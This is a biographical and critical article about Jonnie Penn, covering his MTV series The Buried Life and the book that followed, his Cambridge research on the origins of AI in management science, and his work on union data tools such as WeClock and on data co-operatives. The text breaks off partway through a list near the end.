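# Jonnie Penn: from The Buried Life to the history of artificial intelligence at Cambridge

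## The Buried Life: the television series, the book and the speaking career

Jonnie Penn is a Canadian historian of technology, author and broadcaster. As of late 2026, he is an Associate Teaching Professor at the University of Cambridge and an Assistant Research Professor at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which studies the nature, ethics and social effects of AI. These titles come from *Academic staff*, the list kept by the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. He is also a Faculty Associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to the center's biography, he co-directs the Cambridge master's in AI Ethics and Society and is a Bye-Fellow (an associate short of a full fellowship) of St Edmund's College. Harvard gives his LCFI title as Senior Fellow, but the Cambridge list is the safer source.

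He came to this work by way of television. In outline:

- 2006: while a student in Montreal, he starts The Buried Life with his brother and two friends.
- 2010: MTV broadcasts two seasons of a series about the project.
- 2011–2012: MTV cancels the series; the four publish a book and tour university campuses.
- By 2013: he is studying at Cambridge, where he goes on to a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science.
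- About 2018: still a doctoral student, he holds fellowships at Google, the MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center, most of which appear in his speaker's biography, TEDxRoma's *Jonathan Penn*.
- After the doctorate: he stays at Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher on a seminar about the histories of AI, then moves into the teaching and research posts above.

### How the project began

Jonnie Penn, his elder brother Duncan, Ben Nemtin and Dave Lingwood, the four founders, came from Victoria, British Columbia. All were students in 2006 and, by their own later accounts, unhappy. Penn told The Harvard Crimson in April 2012 that his brother had just lost a friend, Nemtin was "going through a little depression", Lingwood had gained fifty pounds in a couple of months, and he himself was broke and frustrated with college. Duncan Penn and Lingwood gave more detail in a talk at Longwood University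 in Virginia. They said that Duncan's friend had drowned on the last night of a camping trip, and that Jonnie had lived for a time in a friend's laundry room, between the machines. A student reporter covered the talk in The Rotunda, under the title *Longwood's buried life revealed in Jarman*. By then the group had been telling these stories on stage for years, and each ended with the same line about needing to make a change, but the main facts match what Penn had told the Crimson.

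The list came out of a Skype call. Lingwood told the Crimson that the four wanted to make a film, went off to write down what it might be about, and came back with long lists of things they would like to do. Somebody then suggested doing all of them. They cut these to a single list of 100 items, ranging from planting a tree to going to space, and added a rule that for each item they completed, they would help a stranger do something the stranger had always wanted to do. When the Crimson asked whether the rule was a device for the show, Penn said they had decided on it right at the beginning.

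Penn suggested the name. He told The Daily Northwestern, for *Digging into The Buried Life* (2010), that he had read Matthew Arnold's 1852 poem of that title in his second year of college. Arnold's idea is roughly that everyday business buries a truer life that people sense but rarely reach. One of the Penn brothers (The Clarion, a student paper in Denver, printed only the surname) explained how the poem led to the question the project's members asked everyone they met, "What do you want to do before you die?" He said death "would be a good tool" for cutting through the rubbish.

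### Two seasons on MTV

The founders planned a two-week road trip but ended up travelling for three years in an old bus, filming themselves with small cameras and posting the results online. They had no funding, and Lingwood told Teen Ink for *The Boundless Buried Life* that parties in Victoria kept the project alive. Making a television show was number 53 on their list, but they refused their first offer, which came early. Penn told students at Oakland University in Michigan that the buyer had wanted to make "a cheesy reality show" out of the project, according to The Oakland Post's *Cast of MTV's 'The Buried Life' speak on campus*. They made their own pilot instead.

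MTV took on the project in 2009, on terms unusual for reality television. Blozan reported in *MTV Gets Real* that the four could decide how close the network's film crew came and had a good deal of say in the editing. Donnie Eichar, the story producer whom MTV sent into the field for six months, came from documentaries and had never worked in reality television. He started each day with a list of shots he needed, then let the cast decide what happened. He refused to feed anyone lines. An MTV executive described the network as "hands off", but Eichar replied that there had been "a little pinching".

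The series premiered on 18 January 2010, and its first season ran for eight episodes, until March. The second season began in September and ended on 29 November with a double episode in which the four tried and failed to make a million dollars. Shortly before that finale, Penn was still hoping for a third season. He told Villarreal (2010), in *'The Buried Life'*, that they had also talked about a film, since a trip to space would be hard to edit down to 20 minutes.

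MTV cancelled the series in October 2011, after 18 episodes, and signed the four to develop a replacement. They had already shot footage in Vancouver for a new pilot, according to Playback's *MTV orders pilot for a rejigged The Buried Life*, but no new series came of it. Penn told Sawyer, a student journalist at Murray State University in Kentucky, that he "actually felt relieved" about the cancellation. Each stunt had to outdo the last, and by the second season the group worried that they "would have to fall into faking stuff".

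Penn was one of four co-creators of The Buried Life. Playback and the group's own press release of 26 October 2011, reprinted by TV Series Finale (2011), credited all four at the time without ranking them. Some biographical notices loosely call Penn "the creator", and the Berkman Klein Center writes that he founded the project as a teenager.

The title "executive producer" also needs a small correction. BroadwayWorld's *MTV Greenights Second Season of The Buried Life* (2010), which carries MTV's announcement, lists the four founders as co-executive producers and gives the full title to four people from Reveille, the production company, and one from MTV. Penn did tell the Crimson that "we were executive producers until we hired everybody", which probably describes the early months. His most distinctive job off camera was editing. Nemtin told Metro for *Unearthing the Buried Life* that Penn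 did a lot of it, and Penn recalled nights in the edit basement that lasted until four in the morning.

### Number 95: play ball with Obama

Much of the project's work consisted of talking to people, as the effort to play basketball with Barack Obama shows. That item was not on the 2006 list. Penn told Sawyer that the group added it "a couple years in".

In the summer of 2009 the four went to Washington for the first time, spending five days there with a production crew. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Buried Life' tries to shoot hoops with Obama* (2010), they began by announcing the plan on air at a radio station. The office of CBS anchorman Bob Schieffer heard about it and invited them in, and Schieffer advised them to "talk to the town". People on the street told them to reach Reggie Love, the president's personal assistant. They went to the YMCA where Love exercised but instead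 found Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner swimming laps, and he pointed them toward Love.

They also lobbied members of Congress, playing hockey with Representative Mike Quigley and talking to Senator Claire McCaskill and Representative Baron Hill. Hill emailed the White House chief of staff, and Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood called the White House after meeting them. Nemtin compared the process to running for office and collecting endorsements.

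The West Wing replied, but they did not get a game. The episode that aired on 22 February 2010 showed the failed attempt, as Roll Call's *HOH's One-Minute Recess* (2010) reported. The White House later let them in, probably in March, since MTV's announcement of 12 April 2010 said the visit had happened "just a few weeks ago". It is unclear how much of a game they played. MTV described it as "shooting a few hoops", while the four told Kaufman (2010), in *2010 MTV Movie Awards*, that they "ended up playing basketball with the big man". That September, The Daily Northwestern still reported that the attempt had failed.

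Penn later said that the item took two years. If he meant exactly two years, it began in the spring of 2008, when Obama was still a candidate. The part that reporters covered, from the Washington trip to the White House court, took well under a year.

For the group, the point of number 95 was that anything is possible. MTV insisted that neither it nor Reveille helped with list items. Penn told The Daily Northwestern that every episode of the second season opened with a disclaimer saying so, because viewers of the first had assumed the network was arranging things behind the scenes. MTV may not have helped directly, but the four would have had a harder week in Washington without a television series. They arrived with cameras and a broadcast to offer, and Quigley told Roll Call that his daughters were impressed he would be on MTV.

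### What reviewers made of it

Student reviewers mostly liked the series and were a little surprised that it aired on MTV. *MTV* (2010), a review in the University of Notre Dame's The Observer, found the premise "pretty darn existential for an MTV show". A reviewer at The Channels who had watched a decade of trashy reality television called the series fresh and sincere.

The sharpest criticism came within days of the premiere, in Tubefilter's *'The Buried Life' Cloys from YouTube to MTV* (2010). The reviewer liked the cast and the good deeds but not the list. A bucket list that people write in their twenties tends to slide into dares, and the reviewer wondered at what point ticking off "anchor a news program" just adds to the clutter. This is a good objection on Arnold's terms, because if small busyness buries a life, a hundred errands could do it as well as a job can. Penn came close to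 conceding this when he told Sawyer that the project wasn't really about the list, that he and his friends had gone far past 100 items, and that what mattered was to keep asking the question. The better defence of the show is the half of each episode devoted to a stranger, since it is hard to dismiss reuniting a father with a son he had not spoken to in 17 years as clutter.

A second complaint was that the show might be partly staged. Common Sense Media's review for parents called the show's message "overwhelmingly positive" but said some of the adventures looked "a little staged". The denials all come from people who worked on the series, including Eichar and Penn, so they are weak evidence. Stronger evidence against staging is that five of the 18 episodes, including both halves of the finale, ended with the item still on the list, although producers script failures too.

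Penn also had to answer the charge that the show taught people they were entitled to whatever they asked for. "We're not saying you have the right to get what you want," he told a group of student interviewers in early 2010, according to Teen Ink. He claimed only that people have the right to try. The distinction is fair, but it leaves out the cost of trying and who can afford to spend three years at it without pay.

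### The book and the campus talks

*What Do You Want to Do Before You Die?*, by all four founders, came out on Tuesday 27 March 2012. The publisher's advance listing and MTV News' *'Buried Life' Guys Aim For Best-Seller List With New Book* both give that date. Some listings say April. The confusion may come from pages like Fresh Fiction's *What Do You Want to Do Before You Die?* (2012), which prints "April 2012" just above an on-sale date of 27 March.

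The book mixes the group's own stories with illustrated versions of other people's wishes. Thousands of fans had sent in lists through Facebook, and the four chose their favourite 150 wishes, according to MTV News, or 200, according to NetGalley's *What Do You Want to Do Before You Die?* (2012). The book reached number one on the New York Times list dated 15 April 2012 and stayed on the list for four weeks. This completed number 19 on the group's own list, "Write a bestselling book". Penn is one of the book's four authors, and his later biographies call him a number one New York Times bestselling author because of it.

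Librarians were less enthusiastic about the book than buyers were. Watson (2012), reviewing *What Do You Want to do Before You Die?* for School Library Journal, thought the group's own stories were the strongest part and called the whole "slightly thin, but also slightly inspirational". By Watson's count, the four had completed about three-quarters of their list in six years. Part of the book's proceeds went to a charity for young people with depression and anxiety.

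The group gave talks before it had a book or a television series. Duncan Penn told students at Washburn University in Kansas that they had spoken at campuses ever since the group started out in a garage (*'Buried Life' brings uplifting message to WU*, Washburn Review, 2011). After MTV dropped the show, touring became much of what they did. A nationwide contest decided which universities they visited on one tour, and at St. John's University the first 200 students through the door got to meet the cast (*'Buried Life' Cast Inspires STJ Students to Pursue Their Dreams*, 2012). The talks mixed clips and anecdotes with questions to audience members about their own lists. When a first-year student at Ohio State said she wanted to crowd-surf, the four put on some music and had the audience carry her across the room.

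Alongside the jokes, Penn spoke on these tours about what universities should be for. He told the Ohio State audience, in remarks printed by The Lantern, that college ought to be "the last institution in society" that lets people question how things are run, but that he had found pressure to conform there. He made a similar point to the Crimson in 2012, saying that students are there to innovate but can easily fall into routine. He added that the group never told people to drop out just to follow their dreams. He also encouraged students to think as big as possible in any field, and to "shoot bigger" if the idea wasn't frightening. He mentioned that he had studied American history and that visiting Harvard was like a great history lesson.

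That November, Penn told Distraction Magazine at the University of Miami that he had started to feel "empowered by the futility of life", having stopped believing in some grand meaning that a person has to find. He also said twice that the four had been very lucky, and that they helped people because they felt they owed it to everybody. This was a better answer to the entitlement charge than the one he gave in 2010, because he acknowledged that their success had not come from effort alone. The talks continued without him. Jonnie had already gone to Cambridge to study when Duncan Penn and Lingwood spoke at Longwood in November 2014.

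## The Cambridge doctorate and its argument about the origins of AI

Penn started university at McGill in Montreal before The Buried Life existed. He was still a student after the project's first road trip, although some online biographies say that he dropped out to start it. McGill University's *A to-do list to die for* (2007), posted on 2 March, describes him as an arts undergraduate, and McGill News reported that he had spent the previous summer on the tour.

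Penn eventually got his degree from McGill, since Berkman Klein Center's *Jonnie Penn* and University of Cambridge's *Dr Jonnie Penn* both list it. He may have taken time out during the years on the bus and finished later. The year is unclear, but by April 2012 he was talking to The Harvard Crimson about his studies in the past tense. Some lists of his universities include Harvard, apparently by mistake. Harvard's own page mentions only degrees from Cambridge and McGill, and his tie to Harvard is the Berkman Klein appointment.

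At Cambridge he earned first class honours, a grade that British universities normally give for bachelor's degrees, so he seems to have taken a second undergraduate degree there. He then took a master's in history and philosophy of science (HPS), which studies how people make and justify scientific knowledge. Whipple Library (2019) lists *Automata, axioms and the Air Force* by "Penn, Jonathan" in its index of the department's master's dissertations for 2014–15. The dissertation is about the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of reliability, which explains how a machine can give right answers even when some of its parts fail.

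He stayed in the department for his doctorate, which he finished in 2020 with the historian Helen Curry as his adviser. He was funded as a "Rausing, Williamson and Lipton doctoral scholar", according to TEDxRoma.

### Four founders and their debts

In the usual story, artificial intelligence began in the summer of 1956, when a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire under the name that John McCarthy had chosen for the field. Penn's thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, is an argument against treating that meeting as a fresh start. He covers roughly 1952 to 1961 and traces the work of four men back to fields that already existed:

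- Herbert Simon, a political scientist, drew on management science and on operations research, the use of mathematics and statistics to improve military and, later, business operations.
- Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built the perceptron, an early machine that learned to sort images. He drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek and on a style of statistics that looks for formulas that fit the data, whether or not they describe a law of nature.
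- McCarthy, a mathematician, drew on automatic coding (getting computers to do part of the work of programming) and on his experience of teaching it.
- Marvin Minsky, also a mathematician, drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines.

McCarthy's case shows what Penn means by continuity. *Animo nullius* (Penn, 2023), which came out of a Cambridge seminar on the histories of AI, reports that McCarthy had never tried to program a computer before 1955. Neither Stanford, which he had just left, nor Dartmouth, which had just hired him, owned a suitable machine. IBM invited him for the summer. It was also paying for a computation centre at MIT that 25 other New England colleges could use, and McCarthy, as Dartmouth's representative, was responsible for promoting computing to his fellow academics. Professors made up 40 per cent of his students there. In September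 1958 he and Minsky started MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project with two programmers, a secretary, a typewriting machine and six graduate students.

Penn ends the period with Minsky's 1961 paper, "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He claims that Minsky pulled these strands together into an agenda for the next two decades and, in doing so, obscured where they had come from. It is easy to accept that the paper unified the field, since according to its introductory note the journal had asked Minsky to turn "many varied and independent efforts" into a coherent summary. The claim that he obscured the field's origins needs more care. He did not hide who funded the work, because his acknowledgements name the Army Signal Corps, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research. If he obscured anything, it was the intellectual debt to management, economics and military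 planning, which a survey of technical methods would tend to leave out.

The thesis's broadest claim is that comparing minds with computers helped Americans get used to organising social life through mathematics. This is much harder to establish than the borrowings, because insurers, lenders and operations researchers were all promoting the same change, most of them without any theory of the mind.

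### How the Logic Theorist worked

Of these borrowings, Penn describes Simon's most concretely. Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* is about how large organisations reach decisions. Nobody in an organisation can weigh everything, so the organisation gives each person "decision premises": facts to take as given, goals to accept and rules to follow. A purchasing clerk at a lorry factory, for example, takes it as given that the factory needs 500 tyres by Friday and picks a supplier. The goals also form a chain, because the factory needs tyres to finish lorries and a supplier to get tyres. Means–ends analysis is based on this idea of working back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it.

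In 1955 and 1956 Simon was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force supported. There he worked with Allen Newell, a young mathematician, and J. Clifford Shaw, a former insurance actuary, on a program that would solve problems the way people do. They tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Penn argues that they took decision premises and means–ends analysis from Simon's book to limit how much of the world's complexity the program had to face. In outline, the program, called the Logic Theorist or Logic Theory Machine, worked like this:

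1. It started with a short list of axioms and could add theorems as it went. These played the part of the clerk's premises, since the program never questioned them.
2. Given a theorem to prove, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the target if it swapped one expression for another.
3. If that failed, it worked backwards. Suppose the target was B and it already had "A implies B". Proving A would then be enough, so A became the new target.
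4. It used rules of thumb to choose which routes to try, because checking every possible proof would have taken far too long.

One of the easiest theorems is that if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*. The program had the axiom that if *A* or *A*, then *A*. Replacing *A* with not-*p* gives "if not-*p* or not-*p*, then not-*p*". In *Principia*, "*p* implies *q*" is shorthand for "not-*p* or *q*", so "not-*p* or not-*p*" means "*p* implies not-*p*", which completes the proof. Harder theorems needed several rounds of working backwards. The program proved 38 theorems in all.

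The Logic Theorist does resemble *Administrative Behavior*, and Simon's role in both supports Penn's case. But Simon's book was not the only possible source. Mathematicians had long worked backwards from what they wanted to prove, and Newell had studied under George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* recommends doing so. Means–ends analysis, in which a program measures the gap between its current state and its goal, became a distinct computing method only with the group's next project, the General Problem Solver. The safest version of Penn's claim is therefore that Simon took a way of thinking about limited decision-makers from the study of organizations and applied it to computing, alongside ideas from logic and mathematics. Penn himself allows for the influence of logic.

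### "AI thinks like a corporation"

While still a doctoral student, Penn took this example to a general audience in *AI thinks like a corporation—and that's worrying*, an essay The Economist published on 26 November 2018. Penn wrote that Simon wanted a computer to think like a human, and so he "made it think like a corporation".

Penn's best evidence is a 1957 speech in which Simon told an audience of operations researchers that the real inventor of the computer was the economist Adam Smith. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony used Smith's writing on the division of labour to "manufacture" logarithms, and the English mathematician Charles Babbage then turned de Prony's method into a design for a machine. Penn adds that Simon turned it into software. The essay places the speech in London, but in 2023 Penn described it as a lecture to the Operations Research Society of America, which is probably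 right. Simon may have been flattering his audience a little by crediting the computer to their heroes.

The word "corporation" is also too narrow for the evidence. In the 2023 paper, Penn writes that Simon's framework assumed an organisation with one unchanging motive, "specifically the capitalist prerogative to maximize profit". Yet Simon studied public agencies as well as firms, and he became famous for arguing that people "satisfice" (a term Penn credits to him in the essay), or settle for what is good enough, rather than maximise. Penn also quotes Simon's belief that decision-making in large organisations had not changed for "at least four thousand years", a period that includes many temples and armies without shareholders. "AI thinks like a bureaucracy" would have been a more accurate headline. It also fits the essay's other main example, in which the historian Jon Agar compares the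 British civil service to a computer because both process information through a hierarchy of rules.

### Animo nullius

The 2023 paper extends the argument from the 1950s to the present. Its title plays on *terra nullius*, "land that belongs to no one", the legal fiction that European empires used to take land from the people living on it. Penn glosses *animo nullius* as "no persons' mind" and uses the term for the practice of comparing minds with computers to make another kind of taking look natural.

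Penn argues that AI's reputation as a science of the mind pushes the public, and perhaps judges, to accept that a program "learns" from millions of people's writing much as a person does by reading. If the program is instead described as a statistical process that a company performs on other people's work, this looks more like copying. In his view, the comparison with reading lets companies take control of shared knowledge and sell access to it, and historians have helped them by presenting AI as a descendant of brain science and playing down its roots in administration.

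The most solid part of the paper is its archival work, such as its use of the Rockefeller Foundation's files on the Dartmouth meeting. The organisers asked for $13,500. Warren Weaver, who ran the foundation's natural sciences division, wrote privately that he was "very doubtful" the foundation should do anything. His colleague Robert Morison found the field hard to grasp but approved $7,500 as a "modest gamble". He also urged the organisers to invite psychologists, partly to keep them from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work", but no psychologists took part.

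Penn reads the episode as a sign of how little the founders cared for existing experts, and the letters support that. They are much weaker evidence for his suggestion that the grant partly reflected the foundation's strategy of promoting American power against the Soviet Union. In the passages he quotes, the officers worry about whether the science is good. If anything, the foundation wanted more attention to the brain than the researchers did.

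Penn also has good evidence that metaphors came to be used as literal descriptions. A 1953 book on digital calculators included an apology for using the word "memory". In the early 1950s, Minsky put "learning" in scare quotes when he was writing about machines, but by the late 1950s the quotation marks were gone. Simon and Newell preferred to call their work "complex information processing" but gave in to "artificial intelligence" once that name had caught on.

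Penn suggests three reasons why the vagueness lasted, though he says he is speculating. First, military money went to a few centres. MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70 per cent of the AI funds from DARPA, the defence research agency, between 1970 and 1980. Second, computers spread so fast, from two in the United States in 1950 to 75,000 in 1970, that the vocabulary became established before scholars could correct it. Third, AI kept sharing methods with mainstream economics. These reasons are plausible, but the figures show only that the money was concentrated and that computers spread. Penn notes that historians have yet to study how the spread affected the way people talked about AI.

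For the 2010s and 2020s he relies mostly on other critics, such as Yarden Katz, who argues that companies used "AI" as a flattering label for large-scale data analysis. His most direct evidence is OpenAI's court filing in a lawsuit that the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors brought in July 2023 over the use of their books to train ChatGPT. The company replied that the system reflected "a legitimate scientific advancement" in a field that tries to simulate human reasoning. This is the sort of appeal to scientific pedigree that Penn describes, but it doesn't appeal to neurons. Simon said he was simulating human reasoning at RAND, so a judge who accepted all of Penn's history could still accept OpenAI's sentence. A court also has to decide what the company copied and whether the law allows it, and the origins of the Logic Theorist have little bearing on either question.

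The paper closes with three parallels between colonialism and the data economy, which Penn calls "conjectural". In both, states and companies work together to expand, states let companies govern themselves, as England did with the Massachusetts Bay Company, and gifts and favours draw people into dependence before they have really agreed to it. Penn then raises a problem with his analogy. Citing Kean Birch, who studies how companies turn things into assets, he notes that *terra nullius* concerned property in land, whereas ownership of intangible assets such as AI models rests mainly on contract law. He moves on with an "in any case", but the difference matters because a title to land excludes everybody, while a contract binds the people who agree to it. He also does not discuss the fact that an author whose book goes into a training set still has the book, unlike a family driven off its land.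 She may lose income or control, and that may be a serious wrong, but it is closer to unpaid use than to eviction.

### The brain's share

Penn states his main historical claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the 2023 paper, he traces "elements" of AI's theoretical origins to capitalism, "not neurophysiology". Later he writes that AI built on capitalism "more substantially than on neurophysiology", and elsewhere that the search for machine intelligence did not come from neurophysiology "alone". Only the last version can safely be applied to the field as a whole.

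In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple on-off switches and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other, which gave engineers an idea of how a network might learn. Penn mentions none of the three in the 2023 paper, though they are hard to leave out of an account of even the people he studies. Von Neumann based his theory of reliability, the topic of Penn's master's dissertation, on idealised neurons like McCulloch and Pitts's, and Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis was about brain models.

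Rosenblatt is the most difficult case for Penn. The statistician I. J. Good described him at the time as one of many people who thought AI researchers could learn from physiology. *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the perceptron's history, also traces Rosenblatt's approach to neurophysiology, and Dobson (2024) finds that the designers of early neural networks drew on experiments with animals. Penn has noticed a real resemblance between Hayek's picture of the mind and his picture of a market, since neither has anyone in charge. But Rosenblatt took the idea from *The Sensory Order*, Hayek's 1952 work of psychology about how connections between nerve cells sort sensations.

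Simon's side of the field fits Penn's account better. Good (1959) also observed that most work so far had gone into programs that imitated intelligent behaviour, such as playing chess or proving theorems. Someone could write these programs without knowing anything about nerve cells. *Turing’s Paradox and the Failure of the Sciences of Man* (2024), the introduction to a book from the University of Pittsburgh Press, finds AI's origins in "simple people, not smart machines", meaning simplified models of human beings. This supports Penn on the importance of the social sciences, though a person need not be a capitalist to make such models.

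In the essay, Penn complained that Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's 1993 history relied on interviews with leading researchers and so became histories of ideas. That is fair, since researchers recalling their own breakthroughs tend to leave out what the computers cost. By 2023 he was writing that McCorduck and Margaret Boden, who wrote *Mind as Machine*, "bury" AI's social origins. This goes too far, at least for Boden. She gives McCulloch and Pitts a lot of room because they influenced a lot of people, and a history of ideas can be incomplete without helping anyone to seize anything. Penn's point about resources still stands. RAND had perhaps the largest computing facility in the world in the mid-1950s, and a history that treats this as background will make the founders look more self-sufficient than they were. But the funding can't show whether the ideas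 came from offices or from brains, because the same sponsors funded both lines of research. The navy funded Rosenblatt, and the Rockefeller Foundation had already supported the research behind cybernetics.

### From the 1950s to present systems

In the 2018 essay, Penn moved directly from Simon to present-day AI. He wrote that many current systems resemble "the less imaginative minds of bureaucratic institutions", putting speed and accuracy ahead of originality and morals. He did not support this by examining a particular system, and the remark about originality is less convincing now than it was then.

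Penn's best-documented case, the Logic Theorist, also comes from the branch of early AI that present systems resemble least. Today's systems learn from examples, and Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* treats Rosenblatt's perceptron, not the Logic Theorist, as the first step towards them. Penn has an answer in the 2023 paper, where he sets aside the old rivalry between the two branches and stresses their shared belief that mathematics could capture thought and that the digital computer was the right tool for doing it. They did share that belief, but it concerns method and does not settle whether a system built that way will behave like a clerk, a market or something else.

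The better argument about the present in Penn's essay draws on the political scientist David Runciman, who compares AI to corporations because both are artificial things that people design to take decisions. No one went to jail after the BP oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 people, and Runciman worries that AI will give organisations another way to avoid blame. This argument does not depend on AI's origins, because a company could use software to avoid blame whether its designers had learned from Adam Smith or from the brain.

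## Fellowships at Google, MIT and Harvard, and projects on work and technology

Penn took up most of his fellowships outside Cambridge within about a year, while he was still writing his thesis. None was a degree or a faculty job. The fellowships overlapped, and his biographies list them in different combinations.

- Google Technology Policy Fellow, probably from 2017. Google's programme supports students and researchers while they work at an outside organisation on technology policy. Penn's host was the European Youth Forum, a Brussels body that represents youth organisations. Some biographies give the year as 2018, but the center at Harvard already called him a Google fellow in the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, which came out before that programme began.
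- Assembly Fellow, from 22 January 2018. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran Assembly together, so this one fellowship accounts for mentions of both.
- Visiting scholar at MIT, 2018. Visiting scholars do their own research at a host university. Penn's host was the department that studies science and technology in society. TEDxRoma has him there and in Assembly at the same time.
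- Berkman Klein affiliate from about 2018, now Faculty Associate. Affiliates and associates take part in the center's work while holding jobs elsewhere. Penn was still an affiliate when he was a research fellow at St Edmund's College, according to an older University of Cambridge page.

The Berkman Klein Center also lists a past fellowship at the British National Academy of Writing. The letters FRSA after his name mean he is a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, which is a membership rather than a research post.

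### The Assembly project

Assembly was a one-term programme, mostly for people already working in technology or policy. Its organisers wanted machine-learning engineers, app developers, designers, product managers and communications people, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!* (2017). The 21 participants included Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, and a data strategist from UNICEF. They spent two weeks on design and forming teams, took a course on the ethics of AI with the Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and had twelve weeks to develop a project.

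Penn's project was almost certainly ai-in-the-loop. Its website does not mention Assembly, but all four team members (Penn, Kathy Pham, David Colby Reed and Matt Taylor) were in the 2018 cohort. The name reverses "human in the loop", which means having a person check or correct what an algorithm does. The team wanted community groups to stay in charge and use AI as one source of advice.

They offered training in two sessions. In the first, technologists learned how activists build movements and trust, while activists learned how AI algorithms work. The two groups then met to plan projects together. The Berkman Klein Center's *Assembly project fellowship showcase* also describes another team that year, which worked on facial recognition.

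The contacts seem to have mattered more. The Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab's *2018 Assembly Fellowship* lists Nathan Freitas of Guardian Project, which later built WeClock, as an adviser. Mary Gray and Zittrain, whose ideas Penn used in 2021, were also advisers. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, one of the mentors, wrote a paper with Penn about a year later.

### WeClock

WeClock is a free phone app that lets workers record their working conditions. It came out of the Young Workers' Lab at UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-industry unions. In UNI Global Union's *redefining work* (2019), the lab announced an app that would be "like a fitness tracker for the workday". The app had no name yet, but it was almost certainly WeClock, because Guardian Project was building it. The lab complained that employers had data about work while unions had anecdotes.

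Penn co-developed WeClock, according to his Harvard biography. Bectu's *Clocking big tech* reports that Christina Colclough, then UNI's director of digitalisation, led the team. Guardian Project, which makes privacy software, built the app. Penn was working with Colclough on other union projects at the time and probably contributed more to the idea than to the code.

UNI gave the example of a company where more and more people are burning out. A study there would go like this:

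1. The union and its members decide what to measure and for how long, such as rest breaks and sleep over three weeks.
2. Each member installs the app and agrees to let it log particular things, in this case when the phone moves and when it is on.
3. The app keeps the readings on the phone. For other studies it can log location, steps or the use of other apps, and on Android a worker can mark the start and end of each shift.
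4. At the end, the member looks at the results and chooses whether to send them to the union in anonymised form, keep them or delete them.

Neither UNI nor Guardian Project gets a copy, according to WeClock's *Privacy policy*.

For example, suppose an agency pays a home-care worker for six 45-minute visits, or four and a half hours. Her phone shows that she reached the first client at 8:00 and left the last one at 14:00, so she spent another hour and a half travelling and waiting unpaid. One such day proves little, but a union can use the same gap across thirty colleagues in negotiations. The app can't settle whether the agency owes them money, because that depends on their contracts and the law.

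UNI hoped for "indisputable evidence", which is too much to expect. It suggested measuring how long runners' phones stay still at live events to check whether they get their breaks. But a phone also stays still in a locker, or in the pocket of someone standing at a door. And because members choose what to share, an employer can argue that only unhappy members shared their data.

Few uses of WeClock are documented. The British union Prospect helped test the app before its beta release during the Covid-19 lockdowns, according to Bectu's *Workers taking control of our own data*. Dan Calacci, an MIT doctoral student who worked on the app, told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) about a few pilots with American unions. Calacci was also running a workshop with union leaders in the Global South, who were collecting workers' locations and hours as evidence of wage theft. Neither account mentions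 any wages recovered.

Calacci got a more definite result from another tool, which collected screenshots of pay from hundreds of delivery workers at Shipt. It showed that a new algorithm had cut pay for 41 per cent of the workers in the study. The App Store still listed WeClock for iPhone in April 2026.

### Tools for unions and data co-operatives

In 2019 Penn also co-edited *Connective Action*, UNI's review of digital tools for trade unions. It covers nine projects and tools, plus some ready-made services that unions could adopt, according to *What we're reading*, a page from Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC). The starting question was how unions and young workers could use digital technology to improve young people's jobs and give them more of a voice, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Connective Action* (2019).

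Data co-operatives are a more ambitious version of the same idea. *Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019) describes an organisation that looks after its members' personal data and has a duty to act in their interests. It can analyse the data and use the results to negotiate better services for them. For example, trip records from ten thousand drivers could show what a platform really pays per hour far better than one driver's records.

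Penn and Colclough co-wrote *Data Cooperatives* (Pentland, Hardjono and colleagues, 2019), a white paper that applied this to workers as well as citizens. It asks why so few companies control a resource as powerful as data, and compares the problem with earlier economic shifts, such as the rise of industrial employment. Two co-authors came from MIT's credit union, a member-owned bank, which is a useful model for a data co-operative.

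Penn also gave a talk at Davos in 2019 titled "Collective Bargaining through Personal Data Co-Ops". A data co-operative would resemble a union in that a company can ignore one person who dislikes its terms but not a large group acting together. However, withholding data is harder than withholding labour, because a platform already has its users' past data and usually makes further collection a condition of using the service. A co-operative would need either a legal right to withhold data or enough members to make leaving the platform a real threat.

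### Algorithmic silence

Two years later, Penn called for fewer digital tools in "Algorithmic Silence: A Call to Decomputerize", published in the *Journal of Social Computing* in December 2021 and included in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022). Decomputerisation means withdrawing computing from an activity, whether deliberately or gradually. Penn uses "algorithmic silence" to mean deliberately keeping abstract digital decision systems out of some places where people make decisions. He takes the image from sheet music, where the rests are part of the piece.

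The article is written for critics of technology. When a system goes wrong, critics tend to assume that it will stay and propose audits, better data or ethical principles. These remedies also create work that only experts can do. Citizens then depend on the critics as well as on the companies, and the critics become the kind of technocrats they set out to oppose.

Penn's case rests on the labour that automation needs. All physical systems break down and make errors, so somebody always has to look after them. He brings together five kinds of work that scholars usually study separately:

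- Ghost work, a term from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, is the low-paid online work behind apparently automatic systems. A Stanford team used 49,000 people in 167 countries to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that was important to the AI boom of the 2010s.
- Technical debt is the repair work that programmers put off when they release code that isn't quite right.
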